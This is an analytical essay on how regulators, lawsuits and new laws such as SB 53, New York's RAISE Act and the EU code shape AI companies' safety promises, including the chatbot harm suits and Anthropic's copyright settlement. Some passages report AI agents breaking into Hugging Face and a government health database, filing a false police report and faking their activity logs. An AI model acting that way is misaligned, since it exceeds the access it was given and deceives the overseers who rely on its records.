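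### The FTC's questions

The FTC can act against a company without having given it money or bought its product. It has long treated some voluntary promises as binding, particularly those about privacy. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it. Facebook settled and accepted an order about its future conduct. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion after the FTC accused it of breaking that order. The FTC could enforce a promise about AI safety in the same way if it showed that the promise had misled consumers.

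The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). In each 50-page demand, the agency asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Investigators could compare the marketing with the incident records to check whether the companies had described their products as safer than they knew them to be.

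On 26 October, the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC also demanded testimony from the company's executives. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs models. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the agency (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). A subpoena isn't an accusation, and the FTC hasn't said that either company broke the law.

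Curi writes that the focus on Anthropic appears to confirm the company's warning to investors that the government would scrutinise it disproportionately. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI received the same kind of subpoena, and people at other AI companies also had to testify, but a federal judge had found in August that the government illegally retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. A regulator that investigates the government's critics first would teach companies to avoid criticising the government more than to keep their promises.

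### A lawsuit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The nonprofits' lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

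Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and the AI companies' own warnings, not on a broken promise. It quotes Dario Amodei's estimate that there is roughly a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly" and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". It argues that the companies know they can't reliably control their systems and are building more powerful ones anyway.

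The complaint also lists things AI agents have already done without human instruction, such as gaining unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. The practices it calls unlawful include developing artificial general intelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

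The nonprofits must first show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. California's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023, when it ruled that an organisation can count staff time spent responding to a threat to its mission as a loss, but not time spent on the lawsuit itself.

The nonprofits must also show that the conduct is unlawful or unfair. To show that it is unlawful, they need to identify another law that the companies have broken, and no statute in force in California bans the development of artificial general intelligence. Laws against computer break-ins may cover some of the incidents, but they generally require someone to have acted knowingly, and the companies will say that nobody told the agents to break in. Even if the nonprofits won on this point, a judge could order better containment without banning new models.

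The unfairness claim is more flexible, but it would require one judge to weigh the benefits of AI against the risk of catastrophe for everyone. California courts can decline such cases when an order would involve making complex economic policy or doing a regulator's job. The judge would have to decide, for example, what counts as a new model, and then supervise several of the world's largest companies.

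The executives' warnings are also weaker evidence than they look. One of the Altman quotations, which calls superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence, comes from February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI. A 25% estimate is an opinion about the future of AI in general and doesn't establish how much risk one company's next model would add. The nonprofits probably won't get the freeze they want, but if their case survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, it could produce internal documents as revealing as those from Musk's lawsuit.

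### Whether liability makes companies promise less

A company that can be sued for breaking a promise has a reason not to make one. Brockman's notes are an unusually direct example. He was wary of claiming a commitment that might soon turn out to be a lie, but he and Altman reassured Musk anyway.

Suppose a safety pledge brings a company goodwill worth 10, and breaking it would cost 100 in damages and legal fees. The pledge is worth making only if the company is more than 90% sure of keeping it. If breaking it cost nothing, every company would gain by making it, including those that expected to break it. Liability therefore reduces the number of pledges but makes each one more informative. But the public loses something when a company that is 85% sure makes no pledge, because a pledge might have helped its safety staff win an argument over a launch date.

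Companies outside AI have withdrawn claims for legal reasons. In June 2024 Canada passed a law requiring companies to have adequate evidence for environmental claims, and the Pathways Alliance, a group of the country's largest oil sands producers, removed nearly everything from its website, blaming the new law. The public lost something only if the claims were true.

No frontier developer seems to have said that it reworded a safety pledge for legal reasons. The nearest case may be OpenAI's description of its mission in its tax returns. In earlier returns, OpenAI said it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It dropped both "safely" and the phrase about financial return from its return for 2024, which it filed while Musk was suing it over its mission, so legal caution is a plausible reason for the change. But the shorter wording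 closely matches the charter OpenAI published in 2018, and the company was also restructuring to attract investors.

Anthropic reduced its legal exposure when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, but it gave competition as its main reason for the change. Competition seems to have weakened safety pledges more than liability has.

Liability has a more obvious effect on promises that companies make together. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Less than two months later, the nonprofits sued the same four developers, along with Meta, for refusing to stop. A cautious lawyer might advise a developer not to comment on its rivals' pace, even if the developer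 would like everyone to slow down.

A common argument is that a pledge is worth little if a company will make it only when nobody can enforce it. Courts often take a similar view. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by investors in Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's ethics code after promoting it. The judges called such codes "inherently aspirational". Such rulings give companies a safe way to sound responsible, since "we aim to test thoroughly" is much harder to sue over than "we test every model for four weeks".

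Unenforceable pledges have sometimes had an effect, as the Seoul commitments probably did on several developers. But a vague pledge can do harm if customers or legislators think it is firmer than it is and so ask for less.

Companies also can't escape liability just by keeping quiet. The FTC can act against an unfair practice that causes substantial harm, even if the company promised nothing. A company selling shares to the public must disclose its main risks. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and two days later the nonprofits quoted this in their complaint. If Anthropic had left out the warning, the nonprofits couldn't have quoted it, but its investors might have sued.

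## Lawsuits over harm to users and use of copyrighted works

People injured by a product can sue its developer even if the developer never promised them anything, and so can authors whose books the developer copied. Many of these suits settle before a court decides who was right, but they can still change what other developers do.

One case helps other companies estimate what a similar claim might cost them. Suppose a company could lose $20 million in a lawsuit and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing. Avoiding the trial is worth $2 million to it, plus legal fees. If a jury then finds a competitor liable on similar facts and the company raises its estimated chance of losing to 30%, the $2 million rises to $6 million. In June 2026 YouTube settled with a 15-year-old who said social media had harmed his mental health. CNA's *YouTube settles with teen averting new US addiction trial* (2026) notes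 that this came three months after an unprecedented verdict in a similar case.

Lawsuits also force companies to hand over internal documents, which can lead to further lawsuits. After a case about pirated books exposed how Anthropic had acquired them, music publishers accused the company of pirating songs in the same way. They sued in January 2026, using some of the same lawyers.

Insurers respond to lawsuits too. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. A developer without cover has to pay for any harm out of its own money, so it has more reason to prevent it. Insurance also affects what lawyers allege. Policies don't cover intentional harm, as Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters* explains, so a lawyer who accuses a company of carelessness has a better chance of getting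 money from the insurer.

### The tugs without radios

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Other companies' practices are evidence of what is reasonable. The classic American case on this concerns two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper.

In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed a sheltered harbour around midnight in fair weather, but a gale blew up the next day and each tug lost a barge. Four other tows had already taken shelter, partly because of that morning's radio forecast. The evening forecast was worse, but neither tug received it because the only radios on board were the masters' own and didn't work.

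In *The Tj Hooper*, the court held the tugs Montrose and Hooper liable for lacking suitable radios, even though only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios. Hand (1932) wrote that common practice is usually reasonable, but that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and crews could use it to learn of dangers they had no other way to discover.

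Judge Hand also gave a narrower reason. The industry had no settled custom about radios, since "some had them, some did not", so a court can find that the companies without radios were too slow to adopt them.

### When one developer has a safeguard and another lacks it

This narrower reason fits AI well. Suppose one developer estimates users' ages and moves likely children to a restricted model, while another lets in anyone who types an adult's date of birth. If the second developer's chatbot harms a child, the family could cite the first developer's age check as evidence that such a check was possible and affordable.

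The second developer could reply that the check wrongly restricts many adults, that its own product is less risky, or that the check wouldn't have prevented this particular harm. Families often find the last point the hardest to answer. The master of the Montrose admitted that he would have taken shelter if he had heard the evening forecast, but few chatbot cases will have such direct evidence.

In a 1947 case, Judge Learned Hand expressed the test for carelessness as a formula. A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the loss (L). Suppose an age check would cost $20 million a year and prevent an average of three deaths a year, and a court would value each loss at $10 million. The check would prevent $30 million of losses a year, so leaving it out would be careless. If a competitor already has the check, a jury can see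 what it costs.

American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a company's own later improvement to prove that it was careless before, because that would discourage companies from making improvements. But the rule usually doesn't cover improvements by other companies. So when a developer adds a safeguard, this does little to help the people already suing that developer, but may do more to help people suing its competitors. In the two-company game, this works like a penalty on a company that undercuts alone.

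It can also discourage developers from being the first to add a safeguard. Hand's broader reasoning would allow a court to find an entire industry negligent, but a jury will probably find it easier to blame a company that did less than its competitors, so every developer is a little safer in court if none of them adds an age check.

### The chatbot cases

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, most of them created by other users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had just rehired the founders in a deal worth $2.7 billion. According to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026), Garcia alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide because of intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots.

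The defendants argued that free-speech law protected the chatbots' output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to rule, at that early stage, that the output was speech. She also let Garcia treat the app as a product and sue over defects in its design, such as the lack of proper age checks. Google remained a defendant.

The ruling only let the case continue, and no other court had to follow it. But it showed other families' lawyers which arguments might survive. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google told the court that they had agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms they didn't disclose.

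Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. They also alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but that nobody had stepped in. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its rules by getting around its safeguards.

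The flagged messages could matter because a company is usually liable only for harm it could have foreseen. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is weaker if a company's software had already identified the danger.

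Many more suits followed. A mother sued OpenAI over a suicide that she blames on ChatGPT's design (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, 2026). In another suit, a family alleges that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing a woman's anti-seizure medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, and its partners had filed a dozen suits against OpenAI in California before filing four more in October 2026. One of the new suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). California has combined many of the earlier suits into a single proceeding, so one judge's rulings will affect many families.

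In the same week, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly over its claims that its products were safe. Florida had already sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that nine state courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel. Losing in just one of them could force OpenAI to change its product.

### What happened to Character.AI

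Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high development costs.

Character.AI's accounts suggest that computing costs hurt the company more than lawsuits did. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports figures that 404 Media found in the court papers. From January to August 2026, the company spent about $7 million a month on computing and $2.5 million on staff, while its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. At that rate of spending, it would have lost about $4 million even in its best month, before legal fees. The lawsuits may have made it harder to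 find new investors, but a more profitable company could probably have survived them.

Bankruptcy also limits what the lawsuits can achieve. It normally pauses cases against the company, and people with unpaid claims have to share whatever money is left. The company has more than $50 million of debt, and the offers it received are small by comparison. The winning bidder offered $24.7 million in cash for the app and the continuing business, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), and Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology.

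Character.AI's sale includes chat histories from about 21 million American accounts, including about 2.1 million that belong to minors. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the opening bid would have put no privacy limits on the buyer. Forty-two attorneys general objected, and a judge will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. The attorneys general had also asked for terms on child safety and age checks, because without them a new owner could drop safeguards that the old one had adopted under pressure.

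### What prompted the limits on minors

If lawsuits caused developers to protect minors better, the safeguards should have come soon after the suits. Some did.

| Developer | Safeguard | Date | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Suicide-prevention messages, stricter models for minors | October 2024 | Garcia sued the same week |
| Character.AI | A separate model for minors, plans for parental controls | December 2024 | Two Texas families had sued days earlier |
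| Google | Gemini for under-13s, on accounts that parents manage | May 2025 | No obvious trigger |
| Meta | Chatbots trained to avoid self-harm and romance with teenagers | August 2025 | Reuters had revealed internal rules that allowed "sensual" chats with children |
| OpenAI | Parental controls | September 2025 | The Raines had sued the month before |
| Meta | Plans to let parents switch off AI characters | October 2025 | The FTC had questioned seven companies about companion chatbots |
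| Character.AI | No open-ended chat for under-18s | November 2025 | California had passed a law on companion chatbots, and two senators had proposed banning them for minors |
| OpenAI | Automatic age prediction | January 2026 | OpenAI had announced it the previous September, on the day bereaved parents testified in the Senate |
| Meta | A pause on teenagers' access to AI characters | January 2026 | A child safety trial in New Mexico was about to begin |

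Lawsuits best explain the timing of safety measures at Character.AI in 2024 and at OpenAI. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said that parental controls were coming, and it launched them 34 days later. It may already have been working on them, but the suit evidently made the announcement urgent. California's governor had not yet signed the law on companion chatbots, though OpenAI could anticipate the bill.

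Press coverage explains Meta's first change better than lawsuits do, since no suit came immediately before it. Google's decision looks mostly commercial. The company wanted to offer Gemini to younger children, and federal law already restricted collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. That age limit matters in a suit filed in November 2026. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reports allegations that Gemini helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide.

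By the autumn of 2025, the causes of new safeguards are nearly impossible to separate. When Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors, it mentioned news reports and questions from regulators but not lawsuits. A company that families are suing has good reason not to mention the suits, and much of the news was about them. The suits probably started the process, the press spread the story, and the threat of legislation made the later safeguards stricter.

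Competitors copied the milder safeguards more readily than the strictest one, excluding minors. Character.AI called its decision to do so "more conservative than our peers" (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). Meta's pause came close, but OpenAI and Google kept their chatbots open to teenagers. Minors held only about a tenth of Character.AI's American accounts, so it could exclude them without losing most of its users. A general assistant that excluded teenagers would lose students who may become paying customers.

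### A settlement that pays states to pursue competitors

Meta's August 2026 settlement with state attorneys general over teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram affects other companies directly, whereas most settlements affect them only by example. Less than ten days into a trial, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and to limit teenagers' late-night access and daily use, without admitting wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

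Meta will pay about $5.3 billion of that only if YouTube and TikTok adopt some of the same changes and each pay about $5.3 billion themselves, according to Calvert (2026) in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*. This offer makes commercial sense for Meta because if only Instagram limits teenagers' time, they can switch to TikTok.

A month later TikTok settled with Alabama. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) found that some of the settlement's wording was identical to Meta's. Alabama gets $116.2 million immediately and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with TikTok. Keller knows of no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose its rules on its competitors, and thinks TikTok's version co-opts government power even more than Meta's.

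The arrangement solves the problem of a company that would accept a safeguard if its rivals did too. But the first company to settle helps write the rules, and it will prefer rules that burden its competitors at least as much as itself. The state suits against OpenAI share many claims with those against Meta, so a settlement with OpenAI could include a similar clause.

### Anthropic's pirated books

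A court can set damages more easily for copied books, which it can count, than for harm to a child. In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic for copying their books to train Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission, because the model used them to produce something very different. He also ruled that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books and scan them. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate websites to build a permanent library, and Alsup held that fair use didn't excuse this.

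Alsup then let the three authors sue on behalf of many others, which greatly increased what Anthropic could lose. American copyright law generally sets a minimum award of $750 for each work and a maximum of $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The final list had about 482,000 books, fewer than the number of pirated copies, mainly because many copies were duplicates or were of books without the necessary copyright registration. The possible damages therefore ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion.

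Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion in September 2025, three months before the trial. That is about $3,100 for each listed book, or roughly $210 for each pirated copy.

In purely financial terms, settling was sensible. Suppose a jury would have awarded either the minimum or the maximum damages. A trial would then have cost Anthropic more than $1.5 billion on average if the chance of the maximum was above about 1.6%. Investors had just valued the company at $183 billion, so the settlement cost less than 1% of that and removed a threat that could have frightened them away. The authors avoided years of appeals, during which a higher court might have excused the piracy or broken up the class.

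A new judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. By then, authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books (Associated Press, 2026, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*). She rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' share too large, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). Many authors will receive much less than $3,000, because legal fees come out of the fund and authors often split the payment with their publishers.

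### Did $3,000 become the going rate?

People who have sued since then have mostly treated the figure as an amount to beat. In December 2025 the journalist John Carreyrou and other writers sued Anthropic and five other companies, complaining that the settlement paid only 2% of the $150,000 maximum for each work. Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split* reports that a judge has since told them to sue each company separately, which makes their strategy more expensive. The music publishers who sued Anthropic in January 2026 sought the maximum for each of some 20,000 songs, or about $3 billion.

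Evidence that the figure has set the price of later deals is harder to find. Two large record companies, Universal and Warner, settled with AI music start-ups in late 2025, but they didn't disclose what they received, and the settlements included licences for future products. A better comparison is a licence that the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors in November 2024, ten months before Anthropic settled. It was worth $5,000 a book for three years of AI training, with half going to the author, so books already had a market price in the thousands of dollars.

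The two prices are similar partly by coincidence, because they paid for different things. HarperCollins was selling permission to train, while Anthropic was paying for past piracy and got no licence. If Alsup was right, a developer can train on a book after buying one copy, perhaps for $20. His ruling therefore gives developers a strong reason to stop using pirate sites but little reason to pay for licences, except to get books they can't easily buy or to avoid further lawsuits.

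Other courts may disagree with Alsup. Two days after his ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but only because the writers who sued had presented too little evidence of harm to their sales. He thought that training without permission would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing books. According to Bot Mutiny, the US government has sided with the developers, telling a court in a case against OpenAI that training on copyrighted writing doesn't break federal law.

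Anthropic's settlement prevented an appeals court from deciding the question in its case. The settlement covers only past conduct involving the listed books, so authors can still sue Anthropic over what Claude writes.

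## How laws adopt company practice

Laws on frontier AI have mostly required what the leading developers were already doing. These laws bind every large developer in advance, whereas courts usually act after someone has suffered harm, and their orders bind only the parties to a case.

In *SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged the industry's existing safety frameworks but objected that not all developers reported enough to protect the public, so it made the reporting compulsory.

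### Clause by clause

The table shows how several company practices appear in California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice. Its sources are the text of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the European code.

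| Company practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Describe how the company sets and tests them | The same, "in detail" | Set measurable tiers, including one the model hasn't reached |
| Safeguards tied to thresholds | Describe how the company applies them | The same, in detail | State what each tier requires |
| A pause if safeguards are late | No requirement | No requirement | Proceed only if the company finds the risk acceptable |
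| System cards | Publish a report at release (a system card will do) | The same | Send a full report to the regulator |
| Outside testing | Report how far outsiders took part | The same | Required, with exceptions |
| Security for model weights | Describe it | The same, in detail | Required, unless a more capable model is free to download |

Neither state requires a pause, and the promise to pause is also the one that other developers weakened most when they copied Anthropic's policy. The European code comes closer to requiring one, but the company decides what level of risk is acceptable and must justify that decision to the regulator.

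Both states added a requirement that developers follow their own frameworks. A developer that skipped a promised test used to risk little more than bad press, but now California's attorney general can sue it.

The code can also turn an industry norm into a legal standard. It defines "best practice" as what the providers of the most advanced models accept as best, and "state of the art" as work that goes beyond this. Companies that sign must keep their frameworks at least state of the art, so one developer's better safeguard could raise what the regulator expects of the rest. The standard could also fall if the leading developers all dropped a practice.

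Companies may also have taken ideas from the code. Its exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one appeared in July 2025, and Google DeepMind added a similar exception to its own framework two months later.

In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that replaced much of New York's frontier AI law with California's text. The amendments repeat, almost word for word, California's finding that frameworks are an industry best practice. The original bill, which the legislature passed in June 2025, was stricter than California's law and would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Hochul signed it that December, she objected that its obligations weren't specific enough and announced an agreement to change it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*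 (2026).

New York went further in some ways. Large developers must register with a new state office and pay its costs, and the office can write additional rules.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that train a model with over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | The same, for models developed or used in New York | Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes to include any above 10^25 operations |
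| What they must publish | A framework, and a report with each new model | The same | Summaries of both, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Must they follow their own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they sign the code |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
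| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 and older models exempt until August 2027 |

The American fines are far smaller than the cost of delay. By the earlier estimates, a month's delay could cost Anthropic between $1.2 billion and $3 billion, so it could skip a month of promised testing, pay California's maximum fine a thousand times, and still lose less than it would by delaying. SB 53 doesn't specify what counts as one violation, but a court would have to find more than a thousand for the fines to exceed the cost of delay. In Europe, a fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, which is large enough to affect the decision.

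It isn't certain which companies the American laws cover. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, cites public estimates from May 2026 that put only three models above 10^26 operations, all from OpenAI or xAI. Anthropic isn't on that list, yet it has published a framework to comply with SB 53. The estimates are probably too low, since outsiders can't measure how much computing a developer used.

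### Companion chatbots

Laws on companion chatbots also require measures similar to those a company had already adopted. In October 2024 Character.AI began directing users who mentioned suicide to a helpline. It also began reminding users that its characters weren't real and notifying users after an hour of chatting. New York's law and California's SB 243, both in force by January 2026, require operators to refer suicidal users to crisis services and to make clear that the chatbot isn't human.

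The required reminders are less frequent than Character.AI's. New York requires one every three hours, as does California for users the operator knows are minors. Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, which neither law requires.

According to Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, New York leaves enforcement of its rules to its attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, while California's law may allow class actions by users.

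### One policy becomes two

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a second document in response to the new laws. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025 and was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go beyond the law or differ from it.

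OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, which is both its framework under Californian law and the public summary of its European one. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

A company can now put its bolder promises in the voluntary document and its safer ones in the document the state can enforce. This may keep the threat of lawsuits from discouraging bold promises, but the promises people most want enforced may then carry the least legal risk for the company.

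A court may not fully accept the separation. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so a prosecutor could argue that the voluntary policy is also a framework. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages such risks, wherever they appear, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

When Anthropic published its compliance framework for SB 53, it argued that the law would stop companies from "quietly" abandoning their commitments as competition intensified. Two months later, it openly dropped its pause commitment, the most demanding promise in its framework. SB 53 protected the practice of publishing a framework but had never covered that commitment.

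Legal requirements have also added to OpenAI's public commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the second version of its Preparedness Framework. The European code requires every signatory to assess harmful manipulation, among other risks, and OpenAI includes it in the Frontier Governance Framework. The addition is modest so far, because the company describes its approach to this risk as exploratory and gives no detailed thresholds.

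### The first alleged breach

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

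OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed this model lacked that ability. It conceded that the wording of its Preparedness Framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report. It admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

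Critics thought the original wording was clear and that OpenAI should have changed it before the release if the company meant something else. That seems fair, but SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a changed framework and its reasons, so OpenAI might have been able to change the rule, release the model and explain the change afterwards. The European code is stricter because a signatory must finalise its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market.

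The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and there seems to be no public enforcement action over the release. The dispute gives every developer's lawyers another reason to prefer loose wording.

### What the law missed in July

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, found that SB 53 did not cover the incident, although it seemed to be the kind the law was meant for.

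A "critical safety incident" generally involves death or injury, or a catastrophe that harms more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs. This last category might apply, because OpenAI was testing their hacking, not their honesty. Outsiders may never find out whether OpenAI reported the incident, because the law exempts such reports from public records requests.

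State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed that bill, now want SB 53 strengthened.

Officials turned to older laws. In early August, fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy statutes and asked it to stop testing its models' ability to carry out advanced hacking until it could do so safely (Iowa Department of Justice, 2026). California opened its own investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. In November it sued, accusing the company of knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, 2026). It also called OpenAI a public nuisance and alleged that the company had made deceptive claims about safety (Scripps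 News, 2026). Public nuisance law is centuries old and doesn't depend on how a company words its framework.

The European rules fit the breach better, at least as written, because the code lists cyberattacks as serious incidents and gives signatories five days to report them. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web.

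### Does a legal minimum raise laggards or lower leaders?

SB 53 should have the most effect on companies that published safety information late or not at all. xAI broke a voluntary promise when it released Grok 4 without a system card in 2025, and a large developer that did the same in California now would be breaking the law.

The European code puts less pressure on companies to publish. Mistral signed it but still had no full public framework in mid-2026. That may comply with the code, which requires companies to publish even a summary only where doing so helps to assess or reduce risk. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that Meta refused to sign, citing harm to innovation. Meta must still obey the AI Act but has to demonstrate compliance another way.

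There is little evidence that the laws lowered anyone's standards. Anthropic blamed competition for its retreat, and OpenAI's and DeepMind's clauses about rivals are older than California's law. No developer seems to have cited a legal minimum as a reason for dropping a safeguard. The more likely danger is that companies will stop improving the enforceable document once it satisfies the regulator. So far the laws have probably raised the minimum for disclosure but barely changed the minimum for safety.

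### Companies as authors of the rules

One view of this history is that companies tried a practice, and legislators saw that it worked and made it a general requirement. The other is that the largest developers persuaded legislators to require only what those developers were already doing.

Advocacy groups, not developers, promoted SB 53. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an analysis of the bill, lists three as the bill's sources: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. The bill also drew on a report by academics and industry experts whom Newsom had convened after his veto. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it.

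SB 53 also differs from what companies proposed. The transparency rules Anthropic proposed in 2025 included no security measures, which surprised CSIS. SB 53 covers security and requires incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally. Its computing threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, not from a company's policy.

But most of the expensive proposals disappeared. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and no later state bill in the CSIS comparison includes that requirement. California's legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. New York's bill lost a similar requirement after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. Illinois, however, kept one in the bill it approved in 2026.

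Developers and their investors also worked against state laws. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California accepted a narrower version, in which an equivalent federal rule on incident reports can replace the state's. Also in August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's assembly. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group.

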